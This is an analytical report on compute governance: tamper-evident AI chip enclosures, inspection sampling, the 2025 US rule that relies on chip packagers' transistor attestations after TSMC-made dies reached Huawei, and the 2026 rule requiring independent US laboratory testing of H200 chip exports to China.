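| Chip package | Packaging plant | Through the boundary itself | All links except those to the HBM | Replace that package or its board |
| Board or tray | Server maker | Air or liquid crosses the wall | Links to other trays and the network | Replace or open the whole unit |
| Rack | Server maker or data centre | Air or liquid crosses the wall | Mainly the wider network | Use a spare GPU, or open the rack |

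Suppose, for illustration, that each GPU has a 1% chance of needing repair in a given year and that failures are independent. An enclosure around one GPU would have a 1% chance of needing to be opened, but in a rack of 72, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^72, or about 52%. The manufacturer could include spare GPUs so that the rack kept working after a few failures. Petrie and Aarne think this would be easier in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, which have a hub-and-spoke network, than in Google's grids of chips, where one failed chip disrupts the routing of data.

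False alarms are a related problem. If each enclosure raised a false alarm only once in 100 years, a data centre with 100,000 of them would have about 1,000 false alarms a year. Each would require an inspection if the enclosures were tamper-evident, but if they permanently disabled the chip, the operator would lose about 1,000 working GPUs a year. This is a strong practical reason to begin with enclosures that only show tampering.

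### How soon this could be ready

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years, meaning that its authors, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, knew of no major technological hurdle. It rates "tamper-proof" chips as only medium feasibility over the same period, meaning that some innovation is necessary but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year.

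Scher and Thiergart report low confidence in most of their estimates and call their assumptions "very optimistic". They assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so their estimate of one to five years would count from when governments made such a commitment. Their entry for tamper-evident chips also includes video surveillance and seals. An operator could add some of these measures to existing chips or apply them to a whole data centre.

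This explains much of the apparent disagreement with more cautious writers. Petrie and Aarne also think seals and cameras would be fairly simple to adapt, and data centres typically already have cameras. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* discusses enclosures around working AI hardware, which are harder to build because of cooling and fast connections, and calls for more research before anyone relies on them. Ansari also classes claims that depend on a secured guarantee processor as "requires R&D". The high rating is therefore reasonable for cameras and seals in data centres, but it gives little reason to expect a packaging plant to produce tamper-evident AI chips soon.

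Thiergart returned to the subject in the SL5 draft of March 2026. It asks chip companies to use tamper protection during design, manufacturing and integration, and to protect the computing cores and memory as well as the key store. It leaves the choice of mechanism to a risk assessment. The draft aims for AI companies to be able to reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029, and warns them to approach chip designers early because hardware security features take years to develop.

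AI companies might pay for tamper-evident hardware to protect their own models, which could bring it to market before any regulation requires it. But a company that buys an enclosure to keep out spies will probably want to open it for repairs. A regulator would need an enclosure that also revealed what the owner had done.

### Evidence needs an inspector

Under the standard of tamper evidence that Ansari favours, tampering should cost commercial and non-state actors more than following the rules, and should leave evidence if a state does it. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which combines records of nuclear material with inspections, cameras and other monitoring. The demands on the hardware differ for each class of adversary:

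- Commercial companies would mostly try to get around the software or licence checks. Signed firmware and a well-designed root of trust could stop them.
- Well-resourced non-state groups could physically attack selected chips. Enclosures would help by concentrating the defences in one strong boundary.
- States have specialised laboratories and could probably defeat the protection on an individual chip. Doing this to thousands of chips would be much less practical, so inspectors should look for physical traces and inconsistencies in the registry.

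This is a sensible way to set engineering requirements, because a measure can be useful against a company even if a state could defeat it. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably compromise the best current enclosures, but find the cost per device difficult to estimate. Ansari's argument depends heavily on that cost. A state could not secretly alter enough chips to train a large model if a laboratory needed a month for each one, but it might be able to if opening each enclosure took an hour.

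Whether tamper evidence works depends less on an attacker's resources than on whether the attacker fears discovery. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers who want to avoid being caught from those who are indifferent to it. Tamper evidence can deter a state that wants to appear to comply with a treaty, or a cloud company that could lose its licence. It can't deter a state that has openly left the treaty, and it does little against a smuggler, however poorly equipped, whose chips are in a building that no inspector will visit. Only a tamper response could work there.

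Where inspectors do have access, they don't need to examine every chip. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers a treaty under which countries declare their advanced AI chips and keep required features in them. Inspectors would check randomly chosen chips at short notice, supported by video surveillance. They would aim to verify that "not many" chips lacked the features, rather than that none did.

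A small sample is often enough for that goal. If an operator has altered 1% of the chips in a large data centre, an inspector who checks n chips at random has a probability of 1 − 0.99^n of finding at least one altered chip. Checking 299 chips gives a 95% chance. The same chance requires only 29 checks if the operator has altered 10% of the chips, but about 3,000 if the operator has altered 0.1%. These figures assume that the inspector recognises every altered chip. If the inspector recognises only half of them, the 1% case requires about 600 checks.

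Nuclear inspections also show that imperfect evidence can be useful. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but think it would be difficult to break the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing. They would combine several kinds of seal and sensor. GPUs are harder to keep sealed than stored nuclear material, though, because they need coolant, data and occasional repairs, and every authorised opening gives the operator an innocent explanation for a broken seal. The comparison is also limited because, as Ansari points out, the IAEA works with the consent of the countries it inspects.

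Random inspection works only for chips on the inspector's list. An operator could leave every declared chip untouched and do prohibited work on undeclared ones, so tamper evidence depends on a registry with few gaps. Tamper evidence also depends on the factory that makes the first measurement. Ansari considers a compromised supply chain a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, because one change during design, fabrication or packaging could affect a whole production run. If someone altered the chips before the factory recorded their original condition, inspectors would later compare them with that record and find no change.

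## The 2025 United States rule that relies on packagers' statements

Most of the registries, enclosures and added security modules described so far exist only as proposals or prototypes, but US export controls already give packaging companies a more modest role. Since January 2025, a packaging company on a government-approved list has been able to state that a finished package contains fewer than a certain number of transistors, and a fab can use that statement as evidence that the product is not an advanced AI chip. This company attestation is a formal statement with legal consequences and, unlike remote attestation, doesn't involve keys or a signal from the chip.

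### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

A fab may not know what product its die will go into. In the rule, BIS (2025) describes a customer who orders a die just small enough to avoid the fab's suspicion, then hires an OSAT to build it into a package that exceeds the legal limit.

This limit defines ECCN 3A090.a, the US export category for the most capable AI chips. It depends on a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is twice the number of multiply-and-add operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip that can do 150 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16, or 4,800, which is just enough to put it in the category. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is also in the category if its performance density is 5.92 or more. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the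 chip's advanced logic dies in square millimetres.

Suppose a fab makes a 600 mm² die with a TPP of 3,000. Its performance density is 5, so the die alone is outside 3A090.a, although a less restricted category covers it. If a packaging plant joins two of these dies, the package has a TPP of 6,000 and is inside 3A090.a, even though the fab did the same work in both cases.

In the case that prompted the rule, the fab, TSMC, apparently did not know who its real customer was. The journalist Alexandra Alper reports that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had TSMC make chips that were later found in AI processors sold under Huawei's name. Huawei was already under heavy US sanctions. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* identifies the processors as Huawei's Ascend 910B.

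BIS did not give the number of dies when it issued the rule. The CSIS report on AI leadership relays an allegation of more than 2 million. John Moolenaar, chairman of the US House Select Committee on China, wrote of "millions" of Ascend logic dies in an August 2026 letter that Tom's Hardware quotes, and called Sophgo a Huawei front company. Two million working dies would be enough for two million single-die accelerators or one million dual-die accelerators.

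Either total would be several times the roughly 140,000 AI chips that Grunewald and Fist estimate were smuggled into China in 2024. The periods differ, and the alleged figure may be too high. Still, a deceptive customer at a fab could obtain far more chips than a smuggler who resells finished GPUs in small lots.

BIS had tried to help fabs recognise such orders. In guidance from October 2023, it told them to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. By 2025 it had concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion could also exceed the 3A090.a limits. Fabs could not depend on reading the design, because a customer's contract could forbid them to analyse the design file, and it can be hard to judge performance from that file anyway. BIS therefore chose two properties that are easier to establish: the manufacturing process, which the fab knows immediately, and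 the number of transistors, which the fab and the OSAT can work out together.

A companion rule, BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), restricted trade with 16 named organisations, 14 in China and two in Singapore. Listing works only against companies the government has already identified, while the rule for fabs and packagers also applies to customers it doesn't know about.

### The presumption and how to overcome it

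The rule covers logic chips, which process data rather than store it. A logic chip is covered if it was made with a 16/14-nanometre or newer process, or if it has non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat. BIS claims authority over foreign plants because their chips are made with American technology, software or equipment.

These criteria cover many chips that have nothing to do with AI. BIS's first list of approved designers includes Apple, Boeing and the payments company Block.

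When a fab or OSAT exports one of these chips, or transfers it to someone else in the same country, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for a data centre. It then has to follow all the licensing rules for such chips unless it can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

1. An approved or authorised designer supplies a datasheet or other statement showing that the chip's performance is outside the 3A090.a limits.
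2. The fab packages the chip itself and states that the package is below a transistor threshold. The packaging must take place outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.
3. An approved OSAT packages the chip and makes the same statement about transistors.

A fab can accept a customer's word alone about performance only if the customer is an approved or authorised designer. The US government has vetted the approved designers, and the first list had 33, including Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Authorised designers need no prior vetting, but they must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that BIS considers lower risk, have no parent company in Macau or an embargoed country, and agree to give information to the fab.

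The fab passes that information to BIS every quarter. Each report lists the designer, the products and the quantities sold. It also includes a vetting form with questions such as whether the customer lacks a website, has ordered an amount out of proportion to its size, or has named a freight company as the final destination. If any answer is yes, the fab must investigate before it proceeds.

BIS gave this reporting duty to fabs because only a few companies can make such chips, and they can help check a much larger number of designers and OSATs. The agency therefore considered fabs a better source of information about customers, though it relied on packagers for information about the finished product.

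The packager's statement matters only for chips that are supposedly too weak to fall under 3A090.a and whose designers are neither approved nor authorised. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs are far above the transistor limits, so the statement cannot exempt them, and Nvidia can vouch for its less powerful chips itself. The chips that need the statement may be a small share of production, but they would probably include any ordered by a front company.

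The presumption would have applied to Sophgo's orders. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have become an approved or authorised designer, so TSMC could have overcome the presumption only by packaging the dies itself or getting a statement from an approved OSAT. Sending bare dies to an unlisted Chinese packaging plant would have required a licence.

### Counting transistors

Under Note 1 to ECCN 3A090.a, which contains the thresholds, the fab or approved OSAT can state either that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, with or without HBM, or that it has no HBM and is under a higher limit. That limit is 35 billion transistors for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for exports completed in 2029 or later. BIS presumably raises the limit over time because it expects ordinary processors to keep growing, and sets it higher for packages without HBM because they are less likely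 to be data-centre AI chips.

The drafting is careless in places. Note 1 has no higher threshold for exports completed in 2028. BIS probably meant the limit of 35 billion transistors to continue until 2029, but a cautious company would use 30 billion. Under another paragraph of the January 2025 text, companies apparently must presume that packages below the thresholds are in 3A090.a, but BIS's explanation applies the presumption to packages above them.

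To estimate the transistor count, a company multiplies the area of each advanced logic die in the package by the number of transistors that the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre, then adds up the results. This can greatly overstate the true number, so a company that gets a result below the threshold can be confident that the true number is below it too. In a borderline case, the company may instead use design software to estimate the number from the chip's layout file.

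For example, a 200 mm² die from a process that fits 100 million transistors into each square millimetre has an estimated 20 billion transistors. An approved OSAT that packages this die alone can state that the count is below 30 billion, even if the package includes HBM. If the OSAT joins two of the dies, the total is 40 billion, which is too high in any year because the most generous threshold requires fewer than 40 billion. The table shows whether a fab's or OSAT's statement would overcome the presumption under the January 2025 text. It also includes a package that combines the same die with a smaller one of 12 billion transistors.

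| Package | Estimated transistors | Export in 2026 | Export in 2027 | Export in 2029 or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 20-billion die, with or without HBM | 20 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One 20-billion and one 12-billion die, no HBM | 32 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
| One 20-billion and one 12-billion die, with HBM | 32 billion | No | No | No |
| Two 20-billion dies, with or without HBM | 40 billion | No | No | No |

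A package that gets a "no" isn't necessarily an AI chip, because transistor count is only a rough guide to performance. A large chip for network equipment, for example, might exceed the threshold without being able to do much AI work. The exporter would still have to obtain a statement of actual performance from an approved or authorised designer, or follow the licensing rules for an AI chip.

The estimate also requires no special equipment. An OSAT can measure a die's area before it closes the package, and it knows how many dies are inside, but it might have to rely on the fab for the process and its transistor density. The packager also knows whether the package includes HBM. The fab lacks both the die count and this information when another company does the packaging.

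### The approved packagers

The first list had 24 approved "OSAT" companies, though BIS used that label loosely. The list included the large contract packagers ASE and Amkor, but also TSMC, Samsung, Intel, IBM and GlobalFoundries, which are better known for making or designing chips. It also included lesser-known companies such as HT Micron in Brazil and KESM in Malaysia. The testing company KYEC was not on the list, and BIS had not added it by June 2025, according to the version of the list in BIS's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740*.

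To make the list, BIS looked for companies that already worked on chips covered by the rule and had headquarters outside Macau and the embargoed countries. BIS and other US agencies then used public sources and other information available to the government to review each company's record on export controls, who owned it, where it operated, what chips it traded in and how well it could prevent diversion.

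Companies that want to join the list must apply. A committee of several agencies examines, among other things:

- the applicant's past compliance with US export controls
- its relationships with American and foreign companies
- its ability to prevent misuse and diversion
- the strength of export controls in its home country
- whether officials should visit before approving it

An applicant must disclose its addresses, ownership and joint ventures, list the advanced chips it expects to handle, and explain how it keeps records. It must also agree to on-site reviews by US officials. BIS can suspend or revoke an approval, and an approved company must report important changes, such as a new owner.

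The agreement on site visits is probably the most useful part of the process for a regulator, because it gives US officials a way into plants in other countries. However, companies make this agreement when they apply, and BIS chose the first 24 companies itself. BIS promised them "supplemental outreach" but did not say they had signed the same commitment.

A company cannot join if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country. BIS's reason is that such companies could come under heavy pressure to give fabs false information. This excludes JCET and Tongfu, including the Penang plant that Tongfu shares with AMD.

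A fab that does its own packaging can use its own statement only if the plant is outside Macau and the embargoed countries. Note 1 sets no such condition for an approved OSAT, although ASE, for one, has plants in China. The note also leaves unclear whether approval of a parent company covers its subsidiaries. BIS could have avoided both problems by approving individual plants, but would then have had to review many more sites.

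### Statements about a package that does not exist yet

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the American chip industry's main trade body, published the most detailed public criticism of the rule. In comments sent to BIS on 14 March 2025, it asked for changes to almost every part of the packagers' role. Its members include many companies that have to comply, so it had an interest in lighter duties, but several of its points concern what a packager can know.

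The most serious problem is timing. If the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the fab needs the OSAT's statement before it ships the wafer. The OSAT has not yet packaged the chips, so it can only describe the package it plans to build, and it needs technical details from the fab to do even that. The association called an accurate statement about the final package "impossible" at this stage and asked BIS to drop the requirement for shipments to approved OSATs.

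This objection is convincing, and BIS would lose less from the proposed change than it might seem. The OSAT faces the same presumption when it exports the finished package, and by then it can examine the product. BIS would lose the OSAT's earlier written commitment, which could help investigators if the OSAT later built something different. BIS would also rely more on the OSAT, because the wafer would leave the fab before anyone made a statement about it.

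The association also argued that a company that only tests chips cannot confirm how many transistors they contain. The rule defines an OSAT as a company that assembles, packages and tests chips, but its application process is open to companies that do any one of these. Some of the companies on the first list, such as Ardentec and Doosan Tesna, specialise in testing. The association wanted BIS to accept applications only from designers and from companies that package or assemble chips.

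That makes sense for a rule based on transistor counts, because an electrical test shows whether a chip works and how fast it runs, but not how many transistors it has. A testing company would be better placed than a packager to measure the performance that defines 3A090.a. BIS did not ask for this measurement in 2025, though the United States has since required laboratory testing for some exports to China.

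A smaller dispute concerns dummy transistors, which do no computing. Designers add them so that etching and polishing affect the whole die evenly. The association complained that BIS had given no guidance on whether to count them. But the rule refers to "both active and passive" transistors when describing estimates from the layout file, which may mean that dummies count. Dummies do not affect the simpler estimate, which uses only die area and process density. The question therefore matters mainly for chips close to a threshold.

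Other requests were about cost. The association wanted an exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. Because several small dies can be combined into a large package, it offered to limit the exemption to chips without HBM or an equivalent capability, such as a die-to-die connection. It also wanted to exempt chips that a fab makes to check its own processes, and wafers on which several customers share space for prototypes. If BIS insisted on controlling shared wafers, the association suggested exempting up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per production run for each end user. The risk at that size seems small compared with the millions of dies in the Huawei allegation.

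The association asked BIS to treat every subsidiary of an approved OSAT as approved. Failing that, it wanted BIS to accept a parent company's statement as sufficient for packages from a plant in an embargoed country. This would be convenient for companies with plants in China, but the person signing might be far from the production line.

BIS does not appear to have published a reply to these objections. When it amended Note 1 in April 2026, it changed only a deadline.

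### How much a statement is worth

The rule shows that a government can give packagers legal duties, including those in other countries. BIS did this without a treaty, new hardware or a new inspectorate. A packager has a strong incentive to comply because BIS can remove it from the approved list, which would give designers without approved status less reason to use it.

The accuracy of the statements is much less certain. BIS expected a vetted OSAT's assessment to be reliable because of the company's "enhanced credibility", but it has published no comparison of statements with actual packages. An OSAT does not have to send an X-ray, a photograph of the dies or a sample with its statement. BIS expected the rule's new requests and reports to add 1,704 submissions and 385 hours of work. That is less than 14 minutes per submission, which is enough time to complete a form from existing records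 but not to inspect a package.

An inspector could check a packager's statement later. The number of dies and their areas do not change after the package leaves the plant, so an official with a finished chip could X-ray it and repeat the calculation. The plant's production records should show the same number of dies. This makes a false statement riskier for the company that signs it, provided that officials sometimes check. BIS can use its right to visit plants for these checks, but it has not published how often it uses that right.

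The rule also provides no evidence about whether packagers can carry out the more ambitious measures, since a packager that can count dies may not be able to install keys securely, add a security module or seal an enclosure on a production line. BIS does not require packagers to register individual chips. The quarterly reports from fabs list product names and quantities but not the identity number of each die, so officials could not use them to trace a particular chip to a particular order.

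### Doubts about enforcement

The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. Within four months, a decision about a different regulation had put the rule's legal force in doubt.

The presumption matters only if exporting a 3A090.a chip requires a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had issued the same week, extended the licence requirement for these chips worldwide. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. A fab might then have been unsure whether it still needed a licence, or a packager's statement, before sending dies to an unknown designer outside China.

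News coverage has sometimes confused the rule for fabs and packagers with another regulation it refers to. The government announced that it would not enforce that other regulation, as Alper reported, but Tom's Hardware reported that the announcement concerned the rule for fabs and packagers.

The Commerce Department had said that the AI Diffusion Rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished the rescission, according to a decision by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, reproduced on congress.wiki (2026). The office concluded on 12 May 2026 that the policy of non-enforcement was itself a rule under the law that lets Congress review regulations. The law firm Pillsbury took this to mean that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. Companies were therefore formally subject to a worldwide licence requirement that the government had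 promised not to enforce.

Members of Congress from both parties pressed BIS to settle the matter. On 17 July 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, warning that the loophole was still open and citing reporting that an unknown number of high-end chips might be reaching Beijing through it (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Kessler had testified that a manufacturer would break US rules if it supplied advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company. According to the committee's announcement of 23 July, Warren's letter also demanded documents and complained that Kessler had not confirmed that BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement.

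Kessler's testimony and Warren's complaint are compatible, because a sale to a Chinese front company can be illegal even if BIS does not enforce a worldwide licence requirement. But a fab may not know that its customer is a front, and the 2025 rule was meant to make it find out. If fabs believed they could skip the rule's checks for customers outside China, a ban on sales to Chinese companies would do less to stop another case like Sophgo's.

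In August, Moolenaar (2026), a Republican, asked BIS for a briefing by the end of the month, its plans to clarify the rule, and information on any investigations into chips diverted because companies had not followed it. BIS does not appear to have announced a penalty against any fab or packager under the rule. This could mean that companies are complying, that violations have gone undetected, or that investigations are still secret.

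Under the original rule, a designer in Taiwan or a lower-risk country could be an authorised designer until 13 April 2026 without applying for approval. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026. Older guides, such as the one by the law firm ArentFox Schiff (2025), still give the April date. After the new deadline, a designer will have to apply for approval to be authorised, and the status will last for 180 days from its application. A designer that applies on 31 December would keep it until 29 June 2027.

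The extension also postponed a larger role for packagers. As long as designers can be authorised simply by agreeing to share information, few of them need a packager's statement. BIS expected about 20 more designers to be approved in the extra time.

### The changes of November 2026

When BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026, it formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. The new rule mainly concerns Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centres, but it also changes which chips need a licence and when a packager's statement can help.

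The worldwide licence requirement no longer applies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS restored its earlier requirements for China and other countries of concern, then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. In those five countries, chips for companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions.

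BIS has kept the presumption for fabs and packagers but left fewer ways to overcome it for designers in places that need a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. The Korean newspaper ETNews reports that the US government has sharply cut back the use of approved OSATs as a fast track for such orders, to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in other countries. It also reports fears that the change will hurt Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packagers.

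BIS thus relies less on packagers for the riskiest customers than it did in January 2025. It said the change would give the US government oversight of companies in certain countries that want to use advanced plants elsewhere. Its concern was with designers, and it did not accuse approved OSATs of making false statements. But a packager's statement about transistors does not show who owns the designer or where the chips will go next. BIS evidently wanted to check both itself for unknown companies in countries with a high risk of diversion.

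Because the worldwide requirement has ended, a fab that presumes a chip is in 3A090.a may now be able to send it to many allied countries without a licence. The presumption should matter most for shipments that still need a licence, including those to Malaysia and Singapore, which both have packaging or testing plants. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept an exception for manufacturing. In its January 2025 form, this exception let private companies outside Macau and the embargoed countries receive advanced chips for production without a licence, as long as they had no parent company in those places and an approved or authorised designer had designed the chips. Most packaging in Malaysia could probably continue on those terms, but a plant with a Chinese parent would not qualify.

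Packagers have another chance to raise the problems of timing and transistor counting, because BIS is accepting comments on the November changes until 19 January 2027.

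## The 2026 United States rule that requires independent testing before export to China

On 15 January 2026, BIS began to consider licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China, provided that an independent American laboratory tests chips from every shipment before the shipment leaves the United States. This is stricter than relying on a packager's attestation, which BIS can accept without anyone testing the chip.

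In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China in exchange for a 25% surcharge (Albergotti, 2025, *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*). BIS put the policy into effect with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It now decides case by case whether to license exports of such chips to China, where it had previously presumed it would refuse. BIS issued the revision as a final rule without inviting comments, whereas it had invited comments on the 2025 rule and received much criticism from the industry.

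### Which chips qualify

A chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (GB/s). BIS calculates TPP as in the 2025 rule. An H200 can do about 495 trillion multiply-and-add operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. That is more than three times the 4,800 threshold for ECCN 3A090.a.

*BIS Reverses Course*, by the data-centre company Introl, gives the MI325X a TPP of 20,800, which is within 1% of the limit. This supports the view of the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, in *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), that the rule seemed narrowly tailored to these two products.

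BIS calls the second measure "total DRAM bandwidth". DRAM is the standard kind of working memory, and HBM is one form of it. The measure is the total data that the processor can exchange per second with all its DRAM, whether inside the package or beside it on the board. If each HBM stack could transfer 800 GB/s, a package with eight stacks would have a total of 6,400 GB/s, just under the limit, and a ninth stack would put the chip over it. Traffic to more distant memory may count as interconnect bandwidth instead, but a designer can't leave it out of both totals.

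The exporter must also show that sales to China will not delay American orders or use up factory capacity that American customers need. It can export to China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States. Introl estimates that this cap would allow up to 850,000 H200s, assuming that American customers had bought about two million and kept 85% of them in the country. The cap also seems to rule out exports of a model designed only for China, because that model would have no American sales.

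### What the laboratory does

A licensed shipment goes through these steps:

1. The exporter applies to BIS. The application gives the chip's specifications, explains any changes to them since the model first shipped, and promises that a qualified laboratory will review every shipment.
2. BIS and other agencies decide whether to grant the licence.
3. When the chips are in the United States, the laboratory chooses a representative sample of the batch and tests it.
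4. The laboratory gives the exporter a certificate confirming that the specifications in the application are accurate.
5. The exporter sends the certificate to BIS and can then ship the chips.

The laboratory has to check at least four properties: TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the amount of DRAM in the package. Interconnect bandwidth is the total rate at which the chip can exchange data with anything outside its package. Each result must be "at or below" the figure in the application.

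In the press release announcing the rule, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), BIS promised that testing would verify the product's "performance and security", but the rule itself does not specify any security property. A laboratory that measured only speed and memory would learn little about hidden functions or weaknesses in the firmware.

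The rule is more exact about independence. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and test there, and no company from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo may control it. It can't have a financial stake in any party to the sale, or gain anything from the export except its testing fee.

Most of the testing companies described so far would not qualify. KYEC would be excluded because it is Taiwanese. Amkor is headquartered in the United States, but Nvidia is one of its customers, and BIS wants laboratories with no ties to manufacturers or suppliers. BIS therefore put this check outside the plants that normally package and test AI chips, even though they already have suitable machines.

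A conflict of interest remains because the exporter chooses the laboratory. A laboratory that often rejected shipments might lose the work to a more lenient competitor. BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another laboratory. But laboratories do not need BIS approval before they start testing, and the rule does not prescribe a test method.

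### How this differs from final test

A chip passes the manufacturer's final test before it reaches the laboratory. The laboratory's test might use the same kind of equipment, but it has a different purpose.

| | Manufacturer's final test | Independent laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Find defects and sort chips into grades | Confirm that chips match the licence application |
| Chips tested | Normally all of them | A sample from each shipment |
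| Tester | The manufacturer or a company working for it | A US laboratory with no stake in the sale |
| Result goes to | The chip's designer | The exporter, then BIS |

A manufacturer tests a chip to confirm that it is at least as fast as its grade, while BIS wants the independent test to confirm that it is no faster than the exporter has stated. A chip too slow to sell as an H200 would fail the manufacturer's test but pass the independent one.

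A laboratory can confirm a chip's minimum performance more easily than its maximum. If a chip reaches a certain speed on a test program, it can run at least that fast, but it might be able to run faster. TPP is a theoretical peak, so the laboratory would also have to establish how many of the chip's computing units are active and how fast they can run. It would probably need documents or software from the designer, which would make the test less independent than it appears from the ownership rules. The measurement would also have to be precise, because a result that was 1% too high would put an MI325X over the limit.

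### How many chips to test

BIS explicitly allows testing a sample, although Particle News' *US Imposes 25% Tariff and US Testing Route* describes the requirement as testing every chip. If 1% of the chips in a large batch are wrong, testing 300 chips at random will catch at least one wrong chip about 95% of the time.

A laboratory has to test a larger share of a small shipment. If 2 chips in a shipment of 200 were wrong, it would have to test 155 of them to have the same chance of finding at least one. BIS asks for a representative sample but doesn't set a size or a level of confidence, so two laboratories could both comply while testing very different numbers of chips.

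Much smaller samples would be enough to detect the simplest violation, in which an exporter sends a whole batch of a faster model under an H200 licence, because the first chip tested would reveal it. Large samples are useful mainly if somebody has mixed a few different chips into a genuine batch. In that case it also matters that the laboratory, rather than the exporter, chooses which chips to test.

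Sampling makes the workload manageable. If each test took an hour, one machine would need about 68 years to test 600,000 chips, roughly the number of H200s in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026. If the same chips travelled in 60 shipments of 10,000 and the laboratory tested 300 from each, the machine would need about two years, and ten machines would need less than three months. BIS calculated only the paperwork, expecting about 100 more licence applications a year, and did not estimate the cost of testing.

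### Why the chips travel through the United States

BIS relaxed its policy only for exports from the United States and kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* explains that chips made in Taiwan must therefore go to the United States first. A direct shipment from Taiwan to China would be much shorter.

Sending the chips through the United States for testing also makes them subject to an import duty. On 14 January 2026, the day before the testing rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25% duty on certain advanced chips, including the H200 and MI325X. According to Particle News, chips imported for American data centres, start-ups, public bodies and civilian industrial uses outside data centres are exempt. Chips that enter the country only for testing on their way to China are still subject to the duty. For a chip with a customs value of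 $20,000, the duty would be $5,000, probably far more than the cost of testing it.

The US Constitution prohibits taxes on exports, which made Trump's 25% surcharge difficult to collect directly. In March, *Nvidia's China Shipments Hit New Hurdle As US Imposes Security Review* (Sri, 2026) reported that officials were considering legal structures that would not look like an export tax. An import duty collects the same percentage, and the testing requirement provides a reason to bring the chips into the country.

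Security is also a reason for the route, because BIS can supervise an American laboratory more easily than a foreign one and American customs officers can examine the cargo. But a laboratory in Taiwan with the right equipment could measure the same four properties, so the need for accurate testing alone does not explain why the chips must go to the United States. BIS's rule does not mention the duty, and the evidence that revenue influenced the choice of location is circumstantial.

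Tom's Hardware, in *US eases Nvidia export restrictions*, identifies another benefit, a traceable logistics trail that customs and Commerce Department inspectors can use to check compliance. This trail is the closest the arrangement comes to registration, but a record of consignments is much less detailed than a chip registry. BIS did not ask laboratories to record each chip's ECID or attach seals. Either task would change the nature of a laboratory's work, because a laboratory that tests a sample does not need to handle the other chips individually.

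### What has been exported

An American enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by 24 February 2026 (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). By May, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy them, but Nvidia had still delivered none. On 14 July, Kessler, a US official, told a House committee that shipments had begun but were "minimal" (Reuters, via AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His description covered shipments to Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

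The first reported substantial deliveries came in August. ByteDance and Tencent had each recently received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000.

By then, China's government was limiting the trade more than the United States was. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), also from Reuters, cites two people who said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. China had let several large internet companies have about 10,000 each, but had not approved large imports to the mainland.

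Holding the chips in Hong Kong can satisfy both the US and Chinese governments. The Financial Times reported that China wanted companies to keep the hardware outside the mainland to protect domestic chipmakers, but BIS offers case-by-case review only for buyers located in China or Macau and presumes that it will refuse Chinese companies' requests for chips elsewhere. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, although the city has its own customs border.

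These figures are poor evidence of how well the testing works. If all 600,000 chips left the United States under the new licences, laboratories must have certified most of them between mid-July and early November. The Reuters report on the stockpile does not mention testing or describe the route the chips took, so it is not enough to confirm either point.

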